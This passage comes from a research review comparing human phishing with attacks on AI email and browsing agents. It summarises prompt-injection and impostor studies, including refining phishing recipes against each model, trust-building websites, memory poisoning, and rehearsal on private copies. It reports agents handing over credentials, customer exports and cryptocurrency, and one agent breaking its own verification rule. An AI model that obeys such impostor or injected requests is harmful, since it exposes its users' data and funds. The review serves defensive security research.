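A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not reflect what caused the model's action. In one TRAP run, GPT-5 clicked without giving any reasoning. Relevance to the task was also not always enough to hijack an agent. On the same food-delivery site, Claude Sonnet 3.7 obeyed the policy notice but told the user that a friendlier version of the message was suspicious.

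A second explanation concerns probability. A language model chooses its next words or action from a range of possibilities, and an attack has to make the attacker's choice more likely than the correct one. The distance it has to cover can be written as

gap = average log-probability of the correct response − average log-probability of the attacker's response.

Gong and colleagues measured this gap on document tasks before adding any injection. The median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for related errors than for unrelated goals, and 45% to 61% smaller for related harms. An instruction that asks for something close to the right answer therefore has a smaller gap to close. This explanation fits their results, though they did not test whether attacks with smaller gaps succeeded more often within each group.

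Training may add to the effect. Developers teach models to resist injection using examples, and a model trained mostly on unrelated commands could learn to reject whatever looks out of place. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection, fell for unrelated instructions on 3% of Gong and colleagues' document tasks but for related errors on 37%. Detection software can have a similar weakness. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that one widely used detector barely beat chance at telling ordinary emails from versions with one added clause claiming authority the user had not granted.

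An instruction can also fit the place where the agent finds it. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting the same instruction in different files of a software project. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often in documentation, such as a to-do list, as in code or data files. Programmers leave instructions in to-do lists, so a command there looks normal. Because only the location changed, the experiment isolates this kind of fit better than most.

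An attack can fit the user's task without any tailoring. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tried to make a banking agent email personal data to an attacker. The attacks succeeded more often when the user had asked about account information or security settings, which already involved looking up data, than when the user wanted to make a payment. An attacker who sends the same instruction to many agents will therefore reach some of them during a suitable task by chance.

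### Facts about the user

Only two of these studies tested a fact about the user, and in both it was a name. AgentDojo's standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 45.8% of cases with no name and 46.1% with the user's correct name, a difference of about two successes in 629 cases. Using a wrong name for the user cut the rate to 23.2%. Addressing GPT-4o as Claude lowered it nearly as much, perhaps because either mistake suggests that the message was meant for someone else.

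Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on banking tasks. The attack succeeded 12.7% of the time with no name, 15.8% with the correct name and 11.1% with a wrong one. If they used the same 64 pairs of tasks and attacks as in their main experiment, the correct name produced about two more successes than no name, and the wrong name about one fewer. Neither difference is large enough to distinguish from chance.

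These results suggest that a wrong detail can cost an attacker more than a right one gains. The rule for guessing facts about people also applies here. Including a guessed name pays only if the guess is right for more than a share

(45.8 − 23.2) / (46.1 − 23.2) ≈ 99%

of users. On the figures from Alizadeh and colleagues, the threshold is only about a third, but so few runs make that estimate very unreliable. An attacker who sends an email to a named person usually knows the name, while one who plants text on a public page does not know whose agent will read it.

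A name also poorly represents the facts used in good spear phishing. It helps the attacker pose as the user but gives the agent no new reason to act. Naming a current project or the colleague who runs it might work better, because it can make a request look like part of the user's work.

Apart from these two tests of a name on a model from 2024, no one has yet isolated the effect of tailoring an attack to the agent's user. He et al. varied how much the attacker knew about the user, but changed other things at the same time. A proper test would keep the attacker's goal, the channel and the reference to the task the same, and compare messages with no personal facts, with true ones and with false ones. It would also need current models and enough runs to detect a gain of a few percentage points.

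## How agents respond to believable requests from impostors

In agent phishing, an attacker poses as someone the user deals with and asks the agent for what they want, so they don't have to disguise the instruction as a step in the agent's task. Most experiments with such requests date from 2026. AgentPhishing, which Tan and colleagues published in October, tests them in the setting closest to an ordinary inbox.

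### Phishing emails refined against each agent

Each agent handled emails one at a time, choosing an action and drafting a reply where needed. The benchmark counted a phishing email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed from the sender. An agent counted as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted a reply that a rule-based check flagged as unsafe. The benchmark scored these choices without carrying them out, so compliance means only that the agent chose to do what the attacker wanted.

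The susceptibility score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Detection accounts for 50% of the score, compliance for 30%, and telling phishing from ordinary mail for 20%.

Tan and colleagues first tried phishing emails from public collections, most of which date from the 2000s. All six agents detected every email and complied with none. The researchers then had a language model write new emails from a basic recipe, a set of writing instructions. They refined the recipe separately against each agent for 25 rounds, keeping a change only if it made the agent's score worse. The table compares the basic recipe with the most effective one found for each agent.

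| Agent | Score, basic | Score, adapted | Detected, basic | Detected, adapted | Complied, basic | Complied, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.12 | 0.95 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 100% | 45% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
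| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage for adapted emails comes from a batch of only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so Qwen's 83% is 10 of 12 and GPT-5.4's 9% is 1 of 11. Choosing the best of 25 rounds also favours lucky batches. When the researchers repeated one test, the score varied by about 0.08 around its average, so luck might add about 0.15 to the best round's score. The top four agents' scores rose by between 0.39 and 0.83, which is too much for luck to explain.

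An agent can score high without giving the attacker anything. It would score 0.7 if it answered every phishing email with a harmless reply. Grok failed to detect most of the emails adapted to it but complied with only a quarter of them, so its score of 0.65 overstates its danger relative to Kimi, which scored 0.74.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's score stayed steady, reaching only 0.06 after 25 rounds of refining a recipe against it. Tan and colleagues also had a model write a universal recipe without refining it against any agent, favouring the kinds of persuasion that went with failures in the pooled results for all six agents. This recipe raised Gemini's score to 0.25, averaged over two batches. It also did better against GPT-5.4 than the recipe refined against that agent, at 0.64 compared with 0.41. Failing to find an agent's weaknesses is therefore poor evidence that it has none. Claude Sonnet 5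 has the best record of the six, since it detected every phishing email from all six adapted recipes and complied with none.

To learn what made emails effective, the researchers rated the persuasion in 180 of them. Of these, 51 escaped detection and 21 led to compliance. Emails that presented the request as part of work already under way escaped detection more often (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match), and urgent emails less often (−0.20). These correlations are weak, and they pool agents that received different emails. If the agents that were easiest to fool happened to receive more emails about ongoing work, presenting requests that way would appear to help even if it had no effect.

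A direct comparison gives better evidence. When the researchers removed the references to ongoing work from the universal recipe, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 58% and its compliance rate fell from 17% to zero. When they used authority and urgency instead, both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected every phishing email. The batches were again small, but the authority and urgency seem to have helped these agents recognise the attacks.

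### Adapting to a model without knowing the user

AgentPhishing tailors emails to the model rather than the user, refining them based only on how the agent behaved. The companies and people in the emails are fictional. An email might mention an earlier discussion that never took place, and the agent cannot look for it because it receives only that email. A real assistant could search the mailbox and find no such discussion. The experiment therefore shows that invented context can be enough to fool an agent that cannot check it, but it does not show what true facts about the user would add.

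Adapting a recipe to the model under attack raised compliance. Qwen complied with 83% of the emails adapted to it and, on average, with 32% of those adapted to the other five agents. Kimi's rates were 58% and 27%. Selecting the best rounds inflates the higher figure in each pair.

When Tan and colleagues tested nine other agents, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of recipe. The agents running GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max each detected less than 10% of emails from the universal recipe and complied with more than 45%, for a combined 27 of 44. The five agents running GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with one of 55. Across all seven recipes, the four weaker agents complied 52% of the time and the five stronger ones 2%.

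The recipe refined against Claude Sonnet 5 never fooled that model, but the four weaker agents complied with 54% of the emails it produced. They complied with 48% of the emails from the recipe that had worked well on Qwen3.7-Plus. Adapting the recipe to the target thus seems to matter most for moderately resistant agents, such as GPT-5.4, because weaker agents often comply with any competent email and the strongest resisted all seven recipes.

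Some of that resistance came from general suspicion. In the test with the universal recipe, the five stronger agents also reported 17 of 45 ordinary emails as phishing, while the four weaker ones reported one of 36. A user might not tolerate an assistant that reports more than a third of harmless mail. But the stronger agents did better on emails from the GPT-5.4 recipe, detecting all 60 phishing emails and reporting only four of 40 ordinary ones.

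### A colleague's request and a suspicious link

Varonis built an email assistant that could take actions, using OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents. It gave the assistant a mailbox full of invented business documents and credentials. The company tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 under generic instructions and under strict ones that told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

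In two of the four scenarios, the attacker posed as a believable colleague. In the first, someone claiming to be the team lead wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and server login details. In the second, the attacker casually asked for the week's customer export and received the records of 247 companies. The strict instructions stopped neither attack. After the first attack, the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had broken the rule about verifying identities.

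The other two scenarios used familiar technical lures. One email offered a gift card through a malicious link. Under the generic instructions, the agent opened the page and filled in the form with made-up details before concluding that it was phishing. Under the strict instructions, it refused at once. The last email asked the agent to connect a fake timesheet application to the user's Google account. The agent checked the address where the login process would send it, visited the site and stopped before granting access.

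Varonis concludes that agents are already better than many users at the technical side of phishing but are weak at judging who is asking. The company, which sells data security, ran a small demonstration with one message per scenario and does not say how many times it ran each. The scenarios also differed in what the agent had to do. The supposed colleagues wanted something the agent could send in a reply, while the lures required it to use an unfamiliar website. A fair comparison would make the same request in both kinds of message.

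### Whether agents miss identity more than technical signs

Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, reports results that conflict with half of Varonis's conclusion. 1Password, which makes a password manager, built SCAM, a benchmark of 30 workplace scenarios. Eight models worked with simulated email, a browser and a password vault, and a user's ordinary requests led them towards a trap. Safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, and every model made at least one critical error, such as giving away a password, in every run.

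In one purely technical trap, a link to a shared document led to a fake Microsoft login page whose address resembled the company's own. Claude Opus 4.6 opened the link, took the user's real password from the vault and submitted it. It told the user only afterwards that the address was a lookalike, and correctly explained how the trick worked. The average safety score in this scenario was 13%.

The models could already recognise the sign, but they did not look for it until after they had acted. When Meller and colleagues added a 1,200-word security guide that told the models, among other things, to examine an address before opening it, every model scored 100% on the scenario. Across the whole benchmark, critical errors fell from 287 to 10.

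In Varonis's first scenario, too, the agent failed because it acted before checking. The message in the team lead's name came from an outside Gmail address, a technical sign as plain as a misspelled link. The agent had a rule about checking identities but did not apply it in time. Checking identity and spotting technical signs are not really separate skills, because an agent often has to read a technical sign to find out who is asking.

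*When Bots Take the Bait* allows a more systematic comparison. The researchers tested five agent frameworks running GPT-4o on 500 browsing tasks they built around deceptive pages, an attack they call AgentBait. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time. In some tasks, the page contradicted a fact the agent had been given, such as a bank's real web address. In others, it made a claim the agent couldn't check. The researchers also varied whether the harmful step conflicted with the user's request.

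| | Step seems to fit the user's request | Step conflicts with the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Page makes a claim the agent can't check | 75.2% | 55.4% |
| Page contradicts a fact the agent has | 72.4% | 53.4% |

A contradiction lowered the attack success rate by only two or three percentage points, which could be chance. A conflict with the user's request lowered it by about 20 points. These agents made almost no use of available evidence that a page was false, and responded much more to whether a step seemed to belong to the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

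In the same experiments, attacks that posed as a further step in the task and attacks that used a trusted identity each succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 63% for urgent ones. The success rate for urgent attacks ranged from 43% to 83% across frameworks, although all of them ran the same model. In a separate test, agents were registering a user for a course when the form asked for something extra. When the form described the extra step as part of that registration, 78% complied, compared with 55% when it gave no explanation and 48% when it named a different course. When the researchers removed words such as "official" and "bank" from pages that relied on a trusted identity, the average success rate fell by 14.3%.

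How an operator words an agent's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) asked 11 models to let through or block 2,000 synthetic emails under ten different sets of instructions. GPT-4o mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. On average, the 11 models let through 7% of phishing emails under the security-first instructions, but they also blocked 57% of legitimate ones.

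These effects are far larger than any Varonis achieved with its strict profile in the colleague scenarios. The tasks may explain the difference, since the models in this study only had to judge an email, while Varonis's agent had a request to fulfil and had to remember to judge it first.

Litvak also shows what can go wrong when an agent relies on one technical sign. When GPT-4o mini was told to compare the sender's web domain with the link's, it caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both, and the detection rate fell to 30.1% among 73 such emails. For the emails that got through, 98% of the model's written explanations were consistent with the rule. The model also blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked to another company's site, such as a shared document or a meeting tool.

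The matching domains showed that the sender controlled the linked site, but not that the sender was honest or had any right to the user's password.

### Who may ask for what

An attacker may not need a false identity. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and computers. Each agent had an owner, but the agents complied with most requests from other people as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner the senders and subjects of 124 emails and then, when asked, the full text of nine.

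Another agent refused a request for the social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so with the number included. It seems to have refused the first request because of its wording, since both requests would have revealed the number. Shapira and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how often such failures occur.

Agents in the same study sometimes checked identity. When a researcher took the owner's display name, the agent noticed the deception in a channel where it already knew the owner and could compare the account's history. It accepted the same name in a new channel, where it had only the name to check.

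In *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a familiar name made attacks much more successful. The researchers placed malicious content in the files, emails and web pages of five simulated workplaces. Email attacks, which appeared to come from trusted colleagues, succeeded in 45% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75% (GPT-5.1) of test cases. The researchers then repeated eight cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 after replacing the colleagues' names in the workplace with job titles. The agent had put all 40 planted secrets into its output when the workplace included names, but it put in only 19 when it had no name to match.

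This comes close to the missing test of personal facts, but the researchers changed what the agent knew about the workplace and kept the attacker's message the same. The result suggests that an attacker gains by naming a colleague whom the agent can find in the user's files. Whether knowing about a project or a job title would help in the same way is untested. The 40 secrets come from only eight cases, so they are not 40 independent results.

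The sender's rank mattered less than whether the request suited their job. An impostor posing as a treasurer got financial information that one posing as a chief financial officer did not, apparently because a treasurer would normally need it. This is only one comparison, but it fits the results of AgentPhishing, where appeals to authority also worked poorly. An attacker would therefore gain more from knowing who does what in a company than from knowing the name of its most senior manager.

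Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused some requests whatever the pretext. It never sent data to an address missing from the workplace's contact list, so a request like the one in Varonis's customer export scenario would probably have failed. It also checked a change in payment details against the user's other files and rejected the change when they didn't match. The attack worked only after the researchers altered several files to match the new details, which requires more access than an outsider usually has. Wei and colleagues found it much easier to get the other models they tested in early trials to comply with such requests.

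Some cases are hard even for an agent that checks carefully. In one scenario on 1Password's SCAM website, an outside partner whom the user trusts but hasn't verified asks for the credentials to a software service. To refuse, the agent would have to question the user's judgement.

### Trust earned through useful help

An impostor can also build a reputation before asking for anything. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 56 simulated office tasks on three coding agents, which can browse the web and run programs. While looking for help, the agent found a website that the attacker controlled. The site gave five pieces of correct advice, which the agent could confirm by trying them. It then presented a harmful action, such as sending out confidential data or deleting files, as the next step. The agent could always finish the task without that step.

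The attack succeeded in 48 of 56 tasks against Codex running GPT-5.5, 38 against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, and 34 against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus, an average of 71.4%. Success required a change in the simulated company's systems, which is a stricter measure than the choices scored in AgentPhishing. But each agent faced each task up to twice, and the attack counted as successful if it worked either time, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

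Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the earlier help by varying how much the site gave. With no help, the attack succeeded 25.0% of the time against Codex and 37.5% against ZCode. With five pieces of advice, the rates rose to 85.7% and 67.9%. Adding the same help to two existing prompt injection methods raised their success rates by 9 and 18 percentage points on Codex and by about 30 and 27 on ZCode.

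Trust is one explanation, but the helpful pages also made the interaction longer. Wei and colleagues found that length alone can weaken an agent's resistance. In a sample of financial cases, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% in 64-turn conversations. To separate the effects of trust and length, an experiment would need a site that gave five pages of useless advice before making the same request.

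Pressure worked here, unlike in AgentPhishing. When Xu and colleagues removed the claimed deadline from the final page, the attack's success rate against Codex fell from 85.7% to 21%. An agent may treat a deadline as a warning sign in a stranger's email but as useful information on a site that has just given it accurate information five times. The deadline's own effect is hard to isolate, though, because removing any one of the page's five persuasive elements cut the success rate to below 30%, and the elements may work only in combination.

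Xu and colleagues conclude that models can mistake passing a check for permission to act, and their trial of defences supports this. When the agents had to confirm that names and reference numbers appeared in a trusted register, the attack still succeeded in 12.5% of tasks on ZCode and 17.9% on Codex. A separate defence allowed a sensitive action only if the user or a system rule had called for it, the task could not be finished safely without it, and the company's permission table authorised it. The attack never succeeded on either agent with that defence.

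This attack requires detailed knowledge of the task but no personal facts about the user. The attacker has to know the workflow, guess what the agent will search for, and find an optional feature of the company's software that can do harm. The researchers tested part of the attack on the public web by posting only the helpful pages. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and followed its advice in 43.

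The newer GLM-5.3-Flash fell for the attack in 67.9% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the older GLM-5.1. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older model checking more and acting less readily.

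## How agents differ from people as targets

In phishing research, each recipient is a separate person, and the attacker knows only what an outsider can learn about them. With an email assistant, thousands of other people may use the same model, the attacker can use it too, and the assistant can already read its user's mail. Some of these differences make attacks more likely to succeed, while others reduce the need for personal facts.

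### Rehearsing against a copy

An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant a manager uses and privately test many drafts of a phishing message on it. Sending all those drafts to the manager would raise suspicion.

If each of n drafts independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the chance of at least one click from n recipients. When p is 3%, a single draft will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success is 78% with 50 drafts and 95% with 99.

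However, the drafts' results are probably not independent, because the drafts ask for the same thing and face the same defences. Suppose drafts work 30% of the time in one situation out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is still 3%, but an attacker who faces one of these situations at random has a 10% chance that at least one of 50 drafts works. If all drafts succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 3%.

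Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on safety tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, shows how misleading the assumption can be. For coding, and for computer use, in which the agent operates a desktop by reading the screen and clicking, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, Anthropic ran each attack by professional testers ten times. Anthropic had switched off its software for detecting injections. The table compares the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded with the number expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario.

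| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Expected scenarios with a success | Actual scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 200 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 200 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
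| Fable 5.1, browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

The results in the first row come mostly from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answered 95% of the requests in that test. The product passes requests to it when safety filters block them from going to Fable 5.1.

In every row, successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios than they would be if attempts were independent. All five successful attempts against Opus 5 in computer use came from the same scenario. In the browsing test, 29 of the 100 attempts in the ten weak scenarios succeeded, and none of the 1,000 attempts in the others did. An attacker who must succeed in one particular situation therefore gains less from repeated attempts than the formula suggests, though one who can choose the situation may gain more by rehearsing to find where attacks keep working.

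More training can also make an attacker much more effective. Gray Swan trained a second version of its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, compared with 0.3% for the first version. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came from a request that filters had passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success, although the filters may have passed the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

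Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model", because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. But an attacker can learn a lot about a standard product by buying it, and if they practise on their own account, only the provider can notice.

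Attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the assistant, which is a reason to expect more successful attacks than the phishing studies suggest. Rehearsal mainly helps them tailor an attack to the model and the task, because the copy contains none of the user's mail. They could fill a test mailbox with invented messages, but they would have to guess which personal facts matter in the real one.

### Repeated attempts against current models

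Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents by prompt injection. It used the entries to build a benchmark of attacks that had worked on several models, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Anthropic used 1,804 of these attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

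| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

Most of the other companies' models that Anthropic lists had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Comparisons between companies are rough, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Fable 5.1 is also one release behind, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

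The benchmark mainly measures resistance to attacks that people developed against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because entrants had often tailored their attacks to those models. The low rates in the table therefore don't contradict the much higher rates that Gray Swan's trained attacker achieved.

Attack success rates also depend on the setting. After 15 attempts, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero when the agent worked through other software tools. VentureBeat reported a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In computer use, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, attackers given 200 attempts per scenario succeeded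 against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios (14%). This is a large improvement, though the tests may have changed in the meantime.

An assistant that handles email through software tools resembles the setting where Fable 5.1 did best. But these tests all use injected instructions, so they don't measure how often an agent would send the customer export to an impostor who asks for it.

### Failures that many users share

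Suppose 10,000 people use assistants that run on the same model, and an attack has a 1% chance of working on each assistant. The average number of victims is 100 whether or not the assistants fail independently. If they do, the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If they all fail together, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 10,000.

The truth should lie somewhere between these extremes, because users give their assistants different instructions and tools, and models don't always respond to the same input in the same way. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, the standard deviation of the number of victims among N users is

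√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]).

If an attack succeeds against an average of 1% of 10,000 users, the standard deviation of the number of victims is about 10 when users' outcomes are uncorrelated. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 100. The counts from Anthropic's browsing test imply a correlation of at least 0.2 or so between two attempts at the same scenario, and the same correlation between users would raise the standard deviation to about 445. The correlation between real users is probably lower, because their situations differ more than repeated runs of one scenario.

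Correlation between agents' failures doesn't by itself change the average number of victims, but it helps an attacker who can test attacks first. If every copy of an agent fails on the same attacks, the attacker can test on one copy and send only an attack that works. An attacker who tests 100 independent attacks, each with a 1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works on all 10,000 users.

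Different models can share failures too. In TRAP, attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time. Anthropic took its browsing attacks from tests against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models. Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.1 in 11% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. This implies that attacks succeeded about one time in six when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with less than 1% of the time when no older model did. An attack developed on an old model could therefore reach users of a new one through another old model in the same product.

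### The case for one reusable attack

The strongest objection to the phishing analogy is that attackers may not need to know anything about their targets, because they can rehearse their attacks and agents share the same failures. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Its results suggest that this overstates the danger, since most attempts failed even in the weak browsing scenarios. But an attack that works on a third of agents, without any research on their users, would still be very profitable.

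Reusable attacks also have a cost advantage. Personal tailoring costs c for every user, while developing a reusable attack costs a fixed amount R, or R/N per user. The reusable attack is cheaper when

N > R / c.

If developing a reusable attack costs $1,000 (an invented figure) and tailoring costs three cents per user, the reusable attack is cheaper for more than about 33,000 users. Unlike automated spear phishing, it is scalable in Herley's strict sense. It also works on people a web search finds nothing about.

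An attacker could still add personal facts to a reusable attack. The model by Heiding and colleagues puts the median value of a click at $3.20. If a successful attack on an agent is worth the same, spending three cents on tailoring breaks even when it raises the success rate by about one percentage point. Including the user's name raised it by only 0.3 points in the larger of the two tests. But access to a company's files could be worth far more than $3.20, and mentioning a project or colleague might help more than using a name. Tailoring could therefore still be worthwhile, but it has to improve on the best reusable attack rather than on a crude generic one.

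Filters can easily recognise a reusable attack when identical text appears in thousands of inboxes, and one report may be enough for the provider to protect everyone. Attackers therefore have a reason to vary each message even if this doesn't make agents more likely to comply. Defenders might mistake the variations for an attempt at persuasion.

The objection is also much weaker when the attacker wants one company's customer records. Access to 10,000 other mailboxes doesn't help, and the request may have to come from a colleague whose name the agent can find. So personal facts remain useful against chosen targets, even though failures shared across agents favour reusable attacks on users in general.

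### Agents that supply the personal details

An attacker who hijacks an agent may not need to research its user. In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that personal agents, unlike agents for single tasks, run continuously, accumulate private information and have tools with extensive permissions. They found critical weaknesses in how OpenClaw (the platform Varonis used) processed prompts, used tools and retrieved memories.

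Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes how an attacker could use this information against the user. The security company placed instructions in documents and emails that Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT would read. In one demonstration, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon, and the instructions made the assistant produce an imitation checkout page that asked for a password and card details. The attacker didn't need to know what the user would ask for, because the assistant matched the page to the request.

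In a second demonstration, the assistant gathered details from its memory and connected services, including the user's home address and usual time for visiting a café. It put these details in a file that sent them to the researchers when the user opened it.

Radware gives no success rates, and both attacks required the user to download and open a file. When Radware retried them later, neither product was still vulnerable. OpenAI's bug-reporting service had rejected the report because, in OpenAI's view, it did not show how the attack differed from persuading someone to open any malicious file. Radware replied that the user had started the conversation and was waiting for an answer from a system they trusted. Phishing research suggests that it matters whether a message fits what the user expects, but Radware did not measure how many users would be fooled.

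Access to private data makes personalization cheaper, but the attacker must first hijack the agent. If that succeeds with probability h, and the user then falls for the deception with probability q, the whole attack succeeds with probability

h × q.

Automated spear phishing in Braunschweig had a click rate of 10.4% without involving an agent. If h, the chance that the attack on the agent succeeds, is only 1%, the rate for Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts, then going through the agent cannot match that click rate even if every user falls for the page. If h is 50%, going through the agent does better once more than 21% of users fall for the page. We would therefore expect attackers to use this method mainly against weak agents, or to steal information that the agent can send without the user's help.

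A hijacked agent could also use years of old messages to write lateral phishing emails to its user's colleagues. Even people with no public profile could then receive accurate personalized messages.

An agent's memory can also let an attacker send a message well before it takes effect. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, a platform for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. On the chat service Discord, they sent an agent a message that contained instructions and ended with an ordinary question. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When a different user later asked it on X to transfer cryptocurrency, the agent retrieved the instructions and sent the money to the attacker's address.

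The attacker did not have to know who would request a transfer, or when. ElizaOS shared its memory across users and services, which let the attack spread. An assistant with a separate memory for each user would limit the damage, but it could still keep a planted instruction until a suitable task came up. Wang and colleagues count it as a separate kind of success when harm occurs after the attacker stops sending anything.

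### Fatigue, updates and office customs

Agents don't get tired or distracted, so attackers gain nothing by catching them at the end of a long day, which should slightly reduce success rates. However, a person who has just deleted nine strange requests will probably be suspicious of the tenth, while an agent that processes each email separately has no record of the other nine. Wei and colleagues also found that long conversations can weaken an agent's resistance.

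Model updates are a much stronger reason to expect fewer successful attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, and from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. A provider can move all users of a product to a better model at once, whereas an employer has to train staff one by one.

An update can also introduce new weaknesses into every user's agent. Anthropic's browsing attacks had a success rate of 0.28% against the earlier Sonnet 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. Agent phishing depends on this kind of mistake, so a model can become more resistant to injection without becoming equally resistant to impostors.

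Agents may also know less than employees about how colleagues normally behave. Some workers surveyed by Francia and colleagues rejected emails because their company would have used another channel. But an ElizaOS agent sent real cryptocurrency to Patlan and colleagues when they replied to its post on X and asked for a small payment. Few people who handle payments would treat a stranger's reply on social media as an instruction.

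OpenAI's tests of workplace judgement suggest that newer models make fewer mistakes of this general kind. The tests gave agents ambiguous instructions and complex permissions in realistic email, messaging and sales applications. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked data in 14.1% of cases and sent unauthorised messages outside the organisation in 12.9%, compared with 4.3% and 1.7% for Astra. Telling the models when to ask the user for confirmation lowered Sol's rates to 8.8% and 8.4%, but Astra's leak rate didn't fall (it was 4.5%). OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult and gives no results for people, so the figures can't show whether agents have worse judgement than employees.

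An assistant could know an office's customs better than a new employee does, because it can search the mailbox for how a colleague usually makes requests. But Varonis's agent used its mailbox to find what the impostor asked for. The protection a user gets from the agent's access to past mail therefore depends on whether the agent looks for evidence about the sender before it acts.

### Which phishing findings apply to agents

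The table combines these differences with the results of the agent experiments.

| Finding about people | For agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that fit the recipient's situation succeed more often | Carries over | Instructions that fit the task and requests that seem part of current work usually do better |
| A familiar sender helps | Carries over | One agent revealed about twice as many secrets when it could match colleagues' names |
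| Wrong details put recipients off | Carries over, on thin evidence | A wrong name halved the success rate in one test on a 2024 model |
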